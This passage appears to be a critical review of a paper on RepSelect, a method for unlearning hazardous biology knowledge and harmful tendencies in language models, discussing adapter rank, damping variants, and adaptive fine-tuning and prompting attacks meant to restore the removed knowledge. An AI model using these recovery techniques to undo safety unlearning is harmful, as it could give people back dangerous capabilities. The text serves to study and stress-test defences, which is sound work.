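Attaching an adapter changed about half of the leading subspace, but the adapter's rank hardly mattered. The directions found with ranks 2 and 32 overlapped with those from rank 8 by 88 to 92%. Directions from two random starts at rank 8 overlapped about as much (90 to 93%). An adapter with very little capacity therefore seems to be enough for this purpose.

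The learning rate mattered far more. Training diverged at three times the default rate, and the resulting directions barely overlapped with the useful ones. Two random sets of 50 directions among 4,096 would overlap by about 1%. This failure is immediately noticeable because the loss rises far above its starting value. The right rate also depends on the model. For the mixture-of-experts model, the researchers searched a range 100 times higher than for the other two.

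The table compares only gradients, so it doesn't show whether these adapters would lead to equally good unlearning. The overlap is also limited evidence, because a large change in the gradient doesn't necessarily improve unlearning. The adapter changed the subspace about as much on biology as on sycophancy and reduced the loss by a similar amount, but it improved the final result only on sycophancy.

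Most of RepSelect's advantage comes from the damping, though the adapter helps with some kinds of behaviour. Sondej and colleagues tested different damping methods without an adapter, and a model could still unlearn well. On animal abuse, also without the adapter, 10 forget examples produced more than half of the maximum effect and 90 produced nearly all of it.

Those tests also led the researchers to recommend a different version from the one used for their main results. This version takes the directions to damp from the retain set and divides by the squares of the singular values on each side. For Qwen on RWKU, the score after an attack was 23.8% with this version and 37.5% with the same damping based on the forget set. On WMDP, the two scores differed by at most 0.8 points.

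This version has a cleaner mathematical justification because it approximates the update that most reduces the model's performance on the forget set for a given amount of harm to its performance on the retain set. It also suggests that RepSelect may succeed more because it preserves performance on harmless text than because it avoids the directions an attacker tends to use. Unlike the original version, however, it needs a retain set.

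### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows how RepSelect works might adapt the attack to it. In the first test of this, the attacker estimates the leading directions from the examples they have and damps them before every training step, as RepSelect does. The table shows the highest percentage score in ten passes.

| Model and data | Original model | NPO | RMU | RepSelect before attack | RepSelect after attack |
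|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | 16.4 | 13.7 | 16.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama, animal abuse | 16.5 | 13.3 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen, biology | 6.8 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen, animal abuse | 14.2 | 13.4 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 10.2 |

The adapted attack reversed little of RepSelect's unlearning, but it also reversed little of the other methods' and was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning in every case. For Qwen's animal abuse tendency, it raised RMU's score only from 3.4% to 4.8%, well below RepSelect's, although ordinary fine-tuning almost completely reversed the other methods' unlearning. Because the attack failed even against fragile unlearning, its failure against RepSelect is poor evidence that RepSelect is robust.

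The other adapted attack makes more sense as a way to undo RepSelect. It removes the 512 leading directions from the attacker's gradient and trains only in what remains, where RepSelect made most of its changes. The researchers tried three step sizes, up to ten times the usual one. The best raised the score on WMDP biology from 2.0% to 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Larger steps recovered no more, and the largest destroyed the model. This is better evidence, though it comes from one model and one data set.

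Prompting didn't bring back much of the knowledge removed by RepSelect either. With five worked examples in the prompt, the Llama model unlearned with NPO rose from 0.139 to 0.511 on WMDP biology, almost level with the original model's 0.517, while the RepSelect model reached only 0.001. The researchers tuned every method separately for this test. They describe the figures as accuracy in one place and as answer probability in another, so it is hard to know what a model that lacked the knowledge would have scored.

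The paper doesn't test an attack with LoRA. It argues that a low-rank attacker would have no effect on the unlearned directions if the adapter's rank is no higher than k and its changes stay within the leading k directions. The second condition is doubtful, because a LoRA adapter spread its changes more evenly than the fine-tuning attack did. In four layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the top 50 directions held 13 to 16% of the adapter's change within the analysed directions, compared with 17 to 27% for the fine-tuning attack. The adapter's changes may therefore extend into weaker directions beyond the leading k. These measurements cover fewer directions than the 512 that RepSelect damps, so they can't settle the question, but training an adapter attached to an unlearned model would.

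### Scale and outside tests

The forget sets were small. The researchers kept only 189 WMDP biology questions, all with answers shorter than 60 characters, and wrote three plain sentences about each. They note that removing enough knowledge for real biosafety would require much larger sets. That could be a problem for the method, because a broad subject has fewer directions that the model doesn't also need for harmless text. Using more than three paraphrases per question made unlearning worse, probably because the later ones were lower in quality. Adding harmless context to the sentences increased the damage to the rest of the model.

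The attack was also small: judging by the typical length of the texts, ten passes over 282 biology paraphrases come to at most about 270,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. Sondej and colleagues chose a learning rate at which recovery levelled off within the ten passes, so repeating the same examples would probably not help much, but new examples might. If weak directions recover slowly, an attacker with a large collection of papers could get considerably further than these tests suggest.

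RepSelect does not modify the attention matrices, although an attacker can train them. In one layer of Llama, these matrices showed a similar pattern, with 33% of the attacker's changes in the top 50 directions, so the damping might work there as well.

Nobody outside the team appears to have published a test of RepSelect. TAR also looked strong until outside researchers re-tested it. RepSelect's code and the logs of its main experiments are public, so it would be straightforward to run a similar re-test with LoRA attacks at several ranks and far more training data.
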